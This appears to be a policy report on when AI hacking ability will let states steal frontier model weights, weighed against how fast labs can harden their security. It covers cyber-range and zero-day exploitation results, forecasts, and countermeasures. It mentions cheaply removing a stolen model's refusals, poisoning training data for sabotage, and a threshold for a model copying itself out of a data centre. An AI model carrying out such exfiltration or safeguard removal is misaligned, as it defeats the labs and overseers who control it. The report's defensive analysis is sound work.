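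The labs may have just enough time to replace their cryptography before such models spread. If they released the models that made the discoveries in January 2027, and open-weight models took the usual four to seven months to catch up, attackers would have similar models between May and August, around the time the labs plan to finish. This assumes that mathematical ability spreads as fast as hacking ability, which nobody has measured. A state could also get such a model sooner by stealing one of the unreleased ones. The discoveries have therefore made those models more valuable to steal while the labs are still replacing the cryptography that protects them.

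## Which events would show that AI can breach hardened targets

A state that finds a much better way into hardened networks will try to hide it, so everyone else will have to infer the offence date from events they can see. The table lists five events to watch for, ordered by how closely each resembles a state breaking into an AI lab.

| Milestone | Status in December 2026 | Who sees it first | Likely delay before the public learns |
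|---|---|---|---|
| Completing an undefended cyber range | Reached in April 2026 | The lab and outside testers | Weeks |
| Completing a range with active defenders | Partly reached | The lab and outside testers | Weeks to months |
| Finding and chaining zero-days in heavily defended software | Reached for browsers and operating systems, less clear for hypervisors and phones | Whoever finds the flaws, then the software's maker | Weeks to months, or years if a state finds them |
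| Breaching a hardened government or lab network in an authorised test | A senator's claim, unconfirmed | The testers and the network's owner | Months, or never |
| Hostile use against such a target | No publicly confirmed case | The victim, if it notices | A year or more |

### Ranges with and without defenders

Test results reach the public fairly quickly. AISI published its Zero Energy results about three weeks after testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A model's developer knows sooner because it tests the model first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that the assessment Anthropic published with Mythos Preview on 7 April covered roughly a month of findings.

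Success on a cyber range can overstate AI's ability to breach hardened targets if the designers left an easy route through, as AISI did in The Last Ones. A poor result can also mislead, because it goes out of date within months. In June, *AgentCyberRange* concluded that frontier systems were not yet reliable at completing an attack from start to finish. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every completed run of Zero Energy.

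The evidence on defended ranges is incomplete. Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody to remove an intruder. The tests in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* included AI defenders, but only on small networks. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. A model would clearly meet the milestone if it repeatedly reached its goal while experienced staff tried to stop it. The testers would also need to report how often the staff detected it, because a state can keep retrying a tool that fails unnoticed but may get only one try with a tool that raises the alarm whenever it fails.

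### Zero-days in heavily defended software

Browsers, phones and hypervisors (programs that let several virtual machines share one computer) are among the best-defended software in common use. Their makers pay outsiders to find flaws and build in barriers that contain an intruder, so an attacker usually has to chain several flaws. A model that can reliably do so has one of the main skills needed to get through a lab's layers of defence.

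In April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. The news aggregator daily.dev lists some of Anthropic's examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets an attacker disable a machine remotely. A 17-year-old flaw in the related system FreeBSD gives an attacker full control without logging in. The list also includes hypervisor software, but gives no number.

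Tests with known flaws provide firmer figures. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models flaws that developers had already patched and asked them to write working attacks on the unpatched versions. One set of flaws came from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The second set also included flaws from the Linux kernel and many open-source projects.

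| Working attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 41 flaws in V8 | 0 | 21 |
| 898 flaws in mixed software, using the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| The same 898, counting attacks through other flaws | 36 | 226 |

The figure of 157 looks low partly because many of the 898 flaws cannot give an attacker control. The test's designers estimated that 60 to 70 percent can, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded with about a quarter of those flaws, given two hours for each. But the testers switched off some of the software's usual protections. They left V8's own barrier on in the smaller test, where full success meant controlling one browser tab, not the whole computer.

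One of the V8 attacks worked almost every time, although the publicly known attacks on the same flaw were unreliable. Reliability matters to a spy, who may have only one chance to use a flaw before the victim notices.

These tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it finds them. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly test exploitation, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch is less sure about the model's lead in finding flaws. The number of severe flaws on record across 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview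 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools he had already used.

There is also good evidence of chaining, which means combining minor flaws into a serious attack. Epoch AI reports that both Cloudflare and the security firm Palo Alto Networks saw Mythos Preview do this. The evidence for phones is indirect. Cheng and colleagues did not attack a phone, but Android phones use both V8 and the Linux kernel.

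In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to be widely available in 6 to 12 months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had much of Mythos Preview's skill by August.

The public usually learns of a zero-day when the software's maker releases a fix, but counting fixes is a poor way to follow progress. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds instead of grouping them, so the count can rise even if the number of flaws doesn't. The count can also be too low, because companies don't have to record the flaws they discover themselves. It also leaves out flaws that a state has found and kept secret, which matter most to a lab.

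### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

In June 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. For a few days, it seemed that AI had already breached some of the best-protected networks in the world.

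Warner made the remark on 11 June at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. Rudd was not among the four witnesses listed on the official page, Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), so the remark is a second-hand account of what he had told Warner. According to the blog Virtual Uncle, Warner made it while arguing that the country should not rely on voluntary testing, an argument that a dramatic example would help.

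In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reports a later, more modest account from an anonymous US official, who said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Finley also reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the tests together through Project Glasswing. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The tests probably used Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 had come out only two days before the hearing.

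After The Economist quoted the claim, people on social media turned it into a report that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions".

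More than 100 security specialists also doubted that Mythos was exceptional. In a letter reported by the Associated Press, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift its restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger, and they were not judging the classified tests. If they are right, though, the claim is more worrying, because other models could find the same flaws.

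Even the strongest version of the claim would not show that a foreign attacker could get into a classified network in the first place. These networks are normally separated from the internet, and the testers presumably started with access that a foreign spy would first have to gain. The tests may show how quickly an attacker could spread after getting in, for example through a dishonest employee or a tampered device. That would still be bad news for labs, since some of the hardest attacks to prevent start this way.

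A test would count as a breach of a hardened network only if a public account described where the model started, how much people helped it, what it reached and whether the defenders responded. Agencies sometimes publish such accounts. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) covers two simulated attacks by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Their results differed greatly, which suggests that one test is not enough to judge all hardened networks.

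The best public example at an AI lab is Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, though there is no sign that the team reached any weights.

The public learned of the classified tests within about two months of Mythos Preview's announcement, but only because a senator mentioned them. Agencies usually do not want to reveal their weaknesses, and a lab that fails its own test may not want customers or investors to know. A real breach could therefore easily stay secret, even though vague remarks spread widely.

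### Hostile use and the delay in detecting it

A confirmed attack by a hostile state would be the most convincing evidence, but only if investigators showed that the target was well defended and that the attack would have failed without AI. The reported breaches at the CIA and FBI might qualify if investigators established both. In October, the NSA and FBI issued a joint advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated and hands-on work (NSA, 2026), but automation alone is not evidence of AI.

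False alarms are also likely whenever an important network fails. The NSA's classified network went down in November, but DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* that there were no immediate signs of a cyberattack and that software upgrades may have been responsible.

The larger problem is that successful spies leave few signs. The SolarWinds operation, which the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, shows how long they can go unnoticed. The hackers were inside SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, by September 2019. In spring 2020 they began hiding their own code in the company's software updates, which about 18,000 customers installed. They then chose far fewer of these customers to spy on, including the US Treasury and other federal departments.

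None of those departments raised the alarm. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. One early clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The hackers had gone unnoticed for about 15 months, and might have stayed hidden longer if they had not attacked FireEye.

A thief with 15 months could take about 24 copies of a two-terabyte model, even if transfers were limited to 10 megabits per second. The thief would need only one, and leaving after taking it would reduce the chance of being found. Even investigators who discovered the break-in might never learn whether AI had helped.

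### Which milestone should trigger action

Let L be the time a lab needs to decide on and build its protection, D the delay before it learns of the event it is waiting for, and G the time from that event to the offence date. The exposed period is then

D + L − G,

if that is more than zero. Confirmed hostile use is the worst trigger because it makes D large and G zero or negative. The table assumes an offence date of July 2027 and a three-year build, both invented, and a hostile attack in that same month that takes as long to discover as SolarWinds did.

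| What the lab waits for | When it learns | When it is secure | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's zero-days | April 2026 | April 2029 | 21 months |
| The Zero Energy results | December 2026 | December 2029 | 29 months |
| Confirmed hostile use | October 2028 | October 2031 | 51 months |

At a hypothetical rate of 0.3 thefts a year, a lab that acted on the zero-days would have a 41 percent chance of at least one theft, compared with 72 percent for a lab that waited for hostile use.

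On these assumptions, even the earliest trigger in the table comes too late to avoid exposure, because the lab would have had to start in July 2024. That summer, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an AI agent in a US government contest found and fixed a flaw in SQLite, a common open-source database, by itself. One bug would have seemed too little evidence to justify rebuilding a company's data centres. The Forum argues that the trend since then was clear enough that the abilities of the 2026 models should not have surprised anyone.

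An early trigger will sometimes be wrong, but a lab can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose that starting the build a year too early wastes $500 million, while starting a year too late adds a year of exposure and a 26 percent chance of a theft that does $100 billion of harm. Society gains from the early start if the alarm is more than about 2 percent likely to be right. For a lab that bears only a tenth of the harm, the threshold is about 16 percent. These figures are also invented, but the 2 percent threshold is so low that waiting for certainty makes little sense.

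AI finding zero-days in heavily defended software is the best trigger for starting slow work, such as choosing sites, agreeing chip requirements and vetting builders. Software makers can check the flaws, the public hears about them fairly soon, and finding them takes skills close to those needed to steal weights. AI has already found such flaws, so a lab that accepts this trigger should be building now.

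A lab needs a later trigger for the measures that slow its research every day. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch on full protection within six months once the option exists. To decide when to do so, a lab could have outside testers use its strongest unreleased model to attack a guarded copy of its own weight enclave. It would learn the result at once, without waiting for a government or a victim to report a breach. If open-weight models kept to their recent lag of four to seven months, a lab that acted on the day its model broke in might finish just in time, but it would probably be late if it spent three months deciding.

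## Forecasts of the two dates, and what the exposed period would look like

Nobody has published a forecast of the offence date. Forecasters have predicted when related events will happen, such as a theft of weights or the release of an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview, and some have estimated when labs will reach each security level. A few of these predictions can already be checked. AI hacking is ahead of the most detailed forecast, while lab security is behind it.

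### The published forecasts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential essay on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work. In its security chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", he predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

Dean's *Security Forecast* of April 2025 is much more detailed. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and draws on two small polls taken at AI security workshops. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, both published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compare it with actual progress.

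In 2026 Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, estimated how soon other developers would match Anthropic's models. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a theft of model weights among its nine predictions.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Key AI breakthroughs leak to China | By June 2026 | His view of lab security |
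| Workshop poll, in Dean | November 2024 | A state steals a US company's frontier weights | Before 2030 (78% agreed) | 27 answers |
| Workshop poll, in Dean | January 2025 | A site as large as OpenAI's Stargate meets SL5 | Before 2028 (41.5% chance) | About ten answers |
| Dean | April 2025 | China steals the leading US lab's weights | Early 2027 | Scenario and polls |
| Dean | April 2025 | That lab reaches SL3, SL4 and SL5 | December 2026, August 2027, December 2027 | Scenario and polls |
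| AI Futures Project | February 2026 | AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | Progress so far at 65% of the scenario's pace |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | August 2026 | A lab would rather lose its programmers than its AI | Mid-2027 | Progress continuing at 75% of the scenario's pace |
| Sentinel | April 2026 | An open model matches Mythos | 15 December 2026 (90% range: May 2026 to May 2028) | Forecasters' average |
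| Sentinel | 2026 | A Chinese model matches Fable | By March 2027 (73% chance) | Forecasters' average |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | An AI-led attack steals a leading lab's complete weights | By the 2027 report | Annual predictions |

Only Dean puts a theft and SL5 on the same timeline. In his scenario, China steals the weights in early 2027, the US government finds out within a month, and a top-priority national effort takes the lab from SL3 to SL5 in about a year. The timeline is short because the theft is discovered quickly. If nobody noticed it, the government would have no reason to start the effort.

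Dean's own polls give this sequence limited support. Participants gave a 47 percent chance that the government would notice a 2027 theft within a month, and a 33 percent chance that, if it knew of such a theft, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 percent chance of both. Dean raised the first figure and allowed a year instead of six months because his scenario assumes unusually fast AI progress and close government involvement. In the larger poll, 63 percent agreed that no company would reach SL5 without strong legal incentives and government help.

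### How the forecasts have fared

Dean expected the leading American lab to be at SL3 in December 2026. The security reviews reported that month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, so he was close. On a finer scale, he put the lab at 2.7 at the end of 2025 and 3.3 a year later. If "at or just below" means 2.9 to 3.0, the two companies are six to eight months behind his schedule. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is harsher and gives neither company the SL3 label, because they are not yet secure against current AI agents, but it says the protection of the weights alone may be better.

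AI hacking ability has probably grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast that by December 2026 the best models would succeed half the time at tasks that take five top professionals five hours, or about 25 hours of work. AISI's range The Last Ones takes one expert about 20 hours, and by May Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts. The comparison is rough, because Dean had typical hacking tasks in mind and the range had no defenders.

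Dean's political forecast has done worse. He expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026, and the scenario team sees no sign of this. A government that has not yet made AI its top priority is less likely to mount a top-priority operation against a lab in early 2027.

The scenario's team estimated real progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace in February and 70 to 90 percent in August. Stretching Dean's dates by the August figures moves the theft from February 2027 to between May and November of that year, and SL5 from December 2027 to between spring 2028 and early 2029. This is a crude adjustment, since the time needed to build a shielded site has little to do with how fast models improve. The scenario still deserves some credit, because forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many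 of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

The two years covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast ended in June 2026. There is no public proof that China obtained the labs' main breakthroughs by spying, but stolen ideas may leave no trace, so the forecast remains unresolved. He was wrong to expect American labs to be years ahead. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard with the same title as his essay, puts the best models from DeepSeek and Alibaba three to six months behind. It concludes that locking down weights can delay a rival but not stop it from getting the technology. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that most of his technical forecasts held up, but that the government project he expected has not appeared and export controls have loosened. Some of Aschenbrenner's political deadlines run to 2028.

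Sentinel's date for an open model at the level of Mythos looks about right. GLM-5.3 had much of Mythos Preview's hacking skill by August.

The State of AI Report's prediction of a theft is still unresolved. Of the 69 earlier predictions the report has graded, 33 came true, but only two of the ten from 2025 did. The prediction counts as correct only if the theft becomes public, so a well-hidden theft would be graded as a miss.

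### What the trend in hacking ability implies

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time lead to very different results. Over 30 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of

2^(30/4.7) ≈ 83 or 2^(30/8) ≈ 13.

A lab could be running SL5 around June 2029, thirty months after December 2026, if the SL5 Task Force meets its goal of 2028 or 2029. AISI's tasks are too short to measure the best models' current horizon. If it were 12 hours, it would reach about 1,000 hours (half a year's work for one expert) by June 2029 on the faster trend, and 160 hours (four weeks' work) on the slower one.

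Neither figure gives a date for breaching a lab, because nobody knows what time horizon a breach requires. Dean's January 2025 poll, one of the few estimates, put the horizon a model would need to copy itself out of an SL4 data centre at roughly 3,000 hours, but that estimate was for a model already running inside and was measured against a team of five. The table shows how much the date depends on this threshold, again starting from 12 hours in December 2026. The 200-hour threshold is invented.

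| Horizon a breach requires | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| 3,000 hours | January 2030 | April 2032 |

A state might not have to wait for either threshold, because its own experts can plan the operation and give a model the shorter jobs. But a model could also exceed 3,000 hours on AISI's tasks and still set off an alarm in a guarded network. AISI says its results do not show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how it will perform against defended real-world systems.

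The trend could also steepen. In Dean's forecast, the hacking horizon rises from 5 hours to 400 in the eight months to August 2027, doubling every 1.3 months, because AI has by then taken over much of AI research. Trends are better at predicting test scores. According to the Frontier Model Forum, researchers in early 2025 extended the trend on a software engineering test and correctly predicted scores of about 87 percent a year later. AI 2027, which assumed faster progress, predicted 85 percent by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5 percent.

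### What an exposed period would look like

An exposed period might feel ordinary inside a lab. A foreign intelligence service could enter through a supplier, spend months learning the network and copy the weights a little at a time, while the lab's own files stayed in place and its products kept running.

The Next Web reports that the route contractors used to access Mythos Preview without permission stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so the access lasted that long almost entirely because Anthropic took so long to notice it.

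In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, cites China's theft of F-35 fighter designs as an older precedent. China first broke into less secure companies that worked on the jet, then used that access to reach others. Ladish also notes that most targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of hacking.

The thief could then run the model in secret. Removing its trained refusals would be cheap, since Ladish's group did this to Llama 2, an older open model, for a few hundred dollars. An intelligence service could use the stolen model to search for zero-days or read intercepted messages without ever offering it to the public. If models from a company in the thief's country suddenly improved, outsiders might attribute the improvement to better research or to copying answers from a public service.

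The country that lost the model would keep planning around a lead it no longer had. If American officials believed they were seven months ahead, they might let a lab spend four on safety tests. After a theft, the rival could use those four months to catch up or overtake. Aschenbrenner's worst case is that a rival steals a model that can automate AI research just before its owner uses it at scale, because the rival could then start the same rapid progress at almost the same time.

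A state that already had a similar model might prefer sabotage to theft. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply as AI research becomes automated, since even a short setback could decide the race. Subtle damage could waste months of computing before anyone suspected an attack. For example, an attacker could alter training data to make a model slightly worse. Limiting outgoing data would not help, because the attacker only has to get a small change in. Dean expected sabotage to slow the leading American lab by about 5 percent in December 2027 and its Chinese rival by 40 percent, because the American models would be much better at hacking.

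Governments might have to respond to a suspected theft without knowing whether it happened. They could take control of labs, restrict foreign staff or retaliate against the suspected thief, and any of these would be a serious mistake if the suspicion was wrong. The AI 2027 team runs a role-playing exercise on such decisions. Players have included lab researchers and congressional staff. The exercise begins in April 2027, after China has stolen the weights of a model that programs better than any person. The team considers this the last point in its scenario that is anything like a robust prediction.

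### Whether the period has begun, and whether defenders can stay ahead

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that all of America's frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. If so, the spies could steal research ideas and might later help steal weights. But they wouldn't necessarily have access to the weights themselves, and human spying would not show that the offence date had arrived, because that date depends on AI-enabled hacking.

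There is a better argument that the period has begun. Two leading labs are at about SL3, so a standard state operation could already have a good chance against them. Since August, any state has been able to download a model that builds complete exploits without help, and may have a better one in private. For the period to start, AI only has to let a state make many more serious attempts on the defences labs have now, even if it can't defeat SL5. The argument's weak point is that there is no public case of an attack on a well-defended target that succeeded because of AI, though such a case would probably stay hidden at first.

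The optimists' best argument is that leading labs get each new model first. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead at about seven months and argues that even this lead gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before the same abilities spread. Even Dean, whose scenario includes a theft, tentatively expected conditions to favour defenders by 2028.

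The defenders' lead helps much less with securing buildings and chips or vetting staff than with securing software, and a determined state will look for whatever the lab has not had time to fix. Defenders could therefore stay ahead in software and still lose the weights through an employee or a supplier.

### What labs and governments can do in the meantime

**Withholding a model.** In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*) that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. The decision is therefore not a clear precedent for keeping a model back because it is dangerous. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

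Keeping Model 2 inside the company helps security because Anthropic doesn't have to install it at every site that serves customers. But its weights are still on machines that staff use every day, so withholding the model protects against misuse better than against theft.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos was more clearly for safety, but it was short. The company at first said Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Seven weeks after announcing the model, it said it would soon offer similar models to all customers because it had made better safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The resulting public model, Fable 5, differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its filters, as rud.is points out. The weights are identical, so a thief who copied them from Fable 5 would have Mythos 5.

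A lab could keep its best unreleased model at one or two sites and give very few people access to it. In the earlier invented example of a lab with six sites, cutting the number of sites to two would lower the chance of a theft over two years from 36 to 24 percent. The lab would have less computing power for that model but could still use its other sites for older models.

Having fewer people on a project also helps. Dean's poll gave a 51 percent chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced employee. If everyone carried the same independent risk, a team of 50 would have a 16 percent chance. Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as evidence that companies can keep secrets even when an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation.

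**Slowing down until security catches up.** OpenAI showed in September that a lab can pause its most advanced training, but the pause lasted less than two weeks. A three-year security build is about five times as long as a seven-month lead, so a lab or country that paused alone for the whole build would fall far behind. A pause would also do nothing to secure models that already exist.

A milder slowdown is more realistic. Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off moving at 90 percent speed and keeping its secrets than moving at full speed and losing them. Like other burdensome protections, a slowdown probably needs a rule that binds all the labs. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further and recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That would give labs ample time to build SL5, but it would also require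 the two rivals to trust or verify each other's restraint, and there is little sign yet that they will do either.

**Government-run secure sites.** A government can vet staff more thoroughly than a company can, draw on classified intelligence and punish leaks with prison. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that states were closely involved in nuclear weapons and space exploration from early on, and that AI is unusual because it developed without such involvement. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even a crash programme by private companies would probably not stop China if the theft were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could reduce China's chance of success to below 10%.

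Ladish guesses that protection against the most capable states would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Governments also lose secrets. Chinese hackers stole 22 million US personnel records, including the forms on which security clearance applicants list their debts and relationships. They could then identify CIA officers posing as diplomats by noticing who was missing from the files. A single national site would also hold the most valuable models together, so one well-placed spy could do more damage.

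The threat of severe punishment might deter a state from stealing a model, but the victim would first have to discover the theft and identify the thief. If the model is worth V to the thief and the chance of being caught and punished is q, the harm from the punishment must exceed V/q. With a one-in-five chance, it must exceed five times the model's value. Few credible threats are that large for a model that could decide a race between great powers.

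Some strategists propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. A country whose weights had been stolen could also attack the data centres where the thief was running them. But it would have to find those data centres, and a physical strike could start a war.

**Planning for a successful theft.** Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that US law require large developers to report a theft of weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it or learning facts that make a theft likely. Developers would also have to test their defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. The proposal includes public investment in resilience to biological attacks and hacking, and some of that resilience would take years to build.

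The 15 days begin only when the lab has grounds for suspicion, so the rule would not help with an undetected theft. A lab could prepare for that case by assuming that each new model will leak, and using that model to help hospitals, banks and power companies fix their software before a thief could use it against them. Project Glasswing was a partial trial of this approach, but most of the flaws it reported in open-source software were still unfixed in November. Paying people to fix those flaws would be worthwhile even if no one ever stole the weights, because it would also protect the public against open-weight models and models that rivals build themselves.
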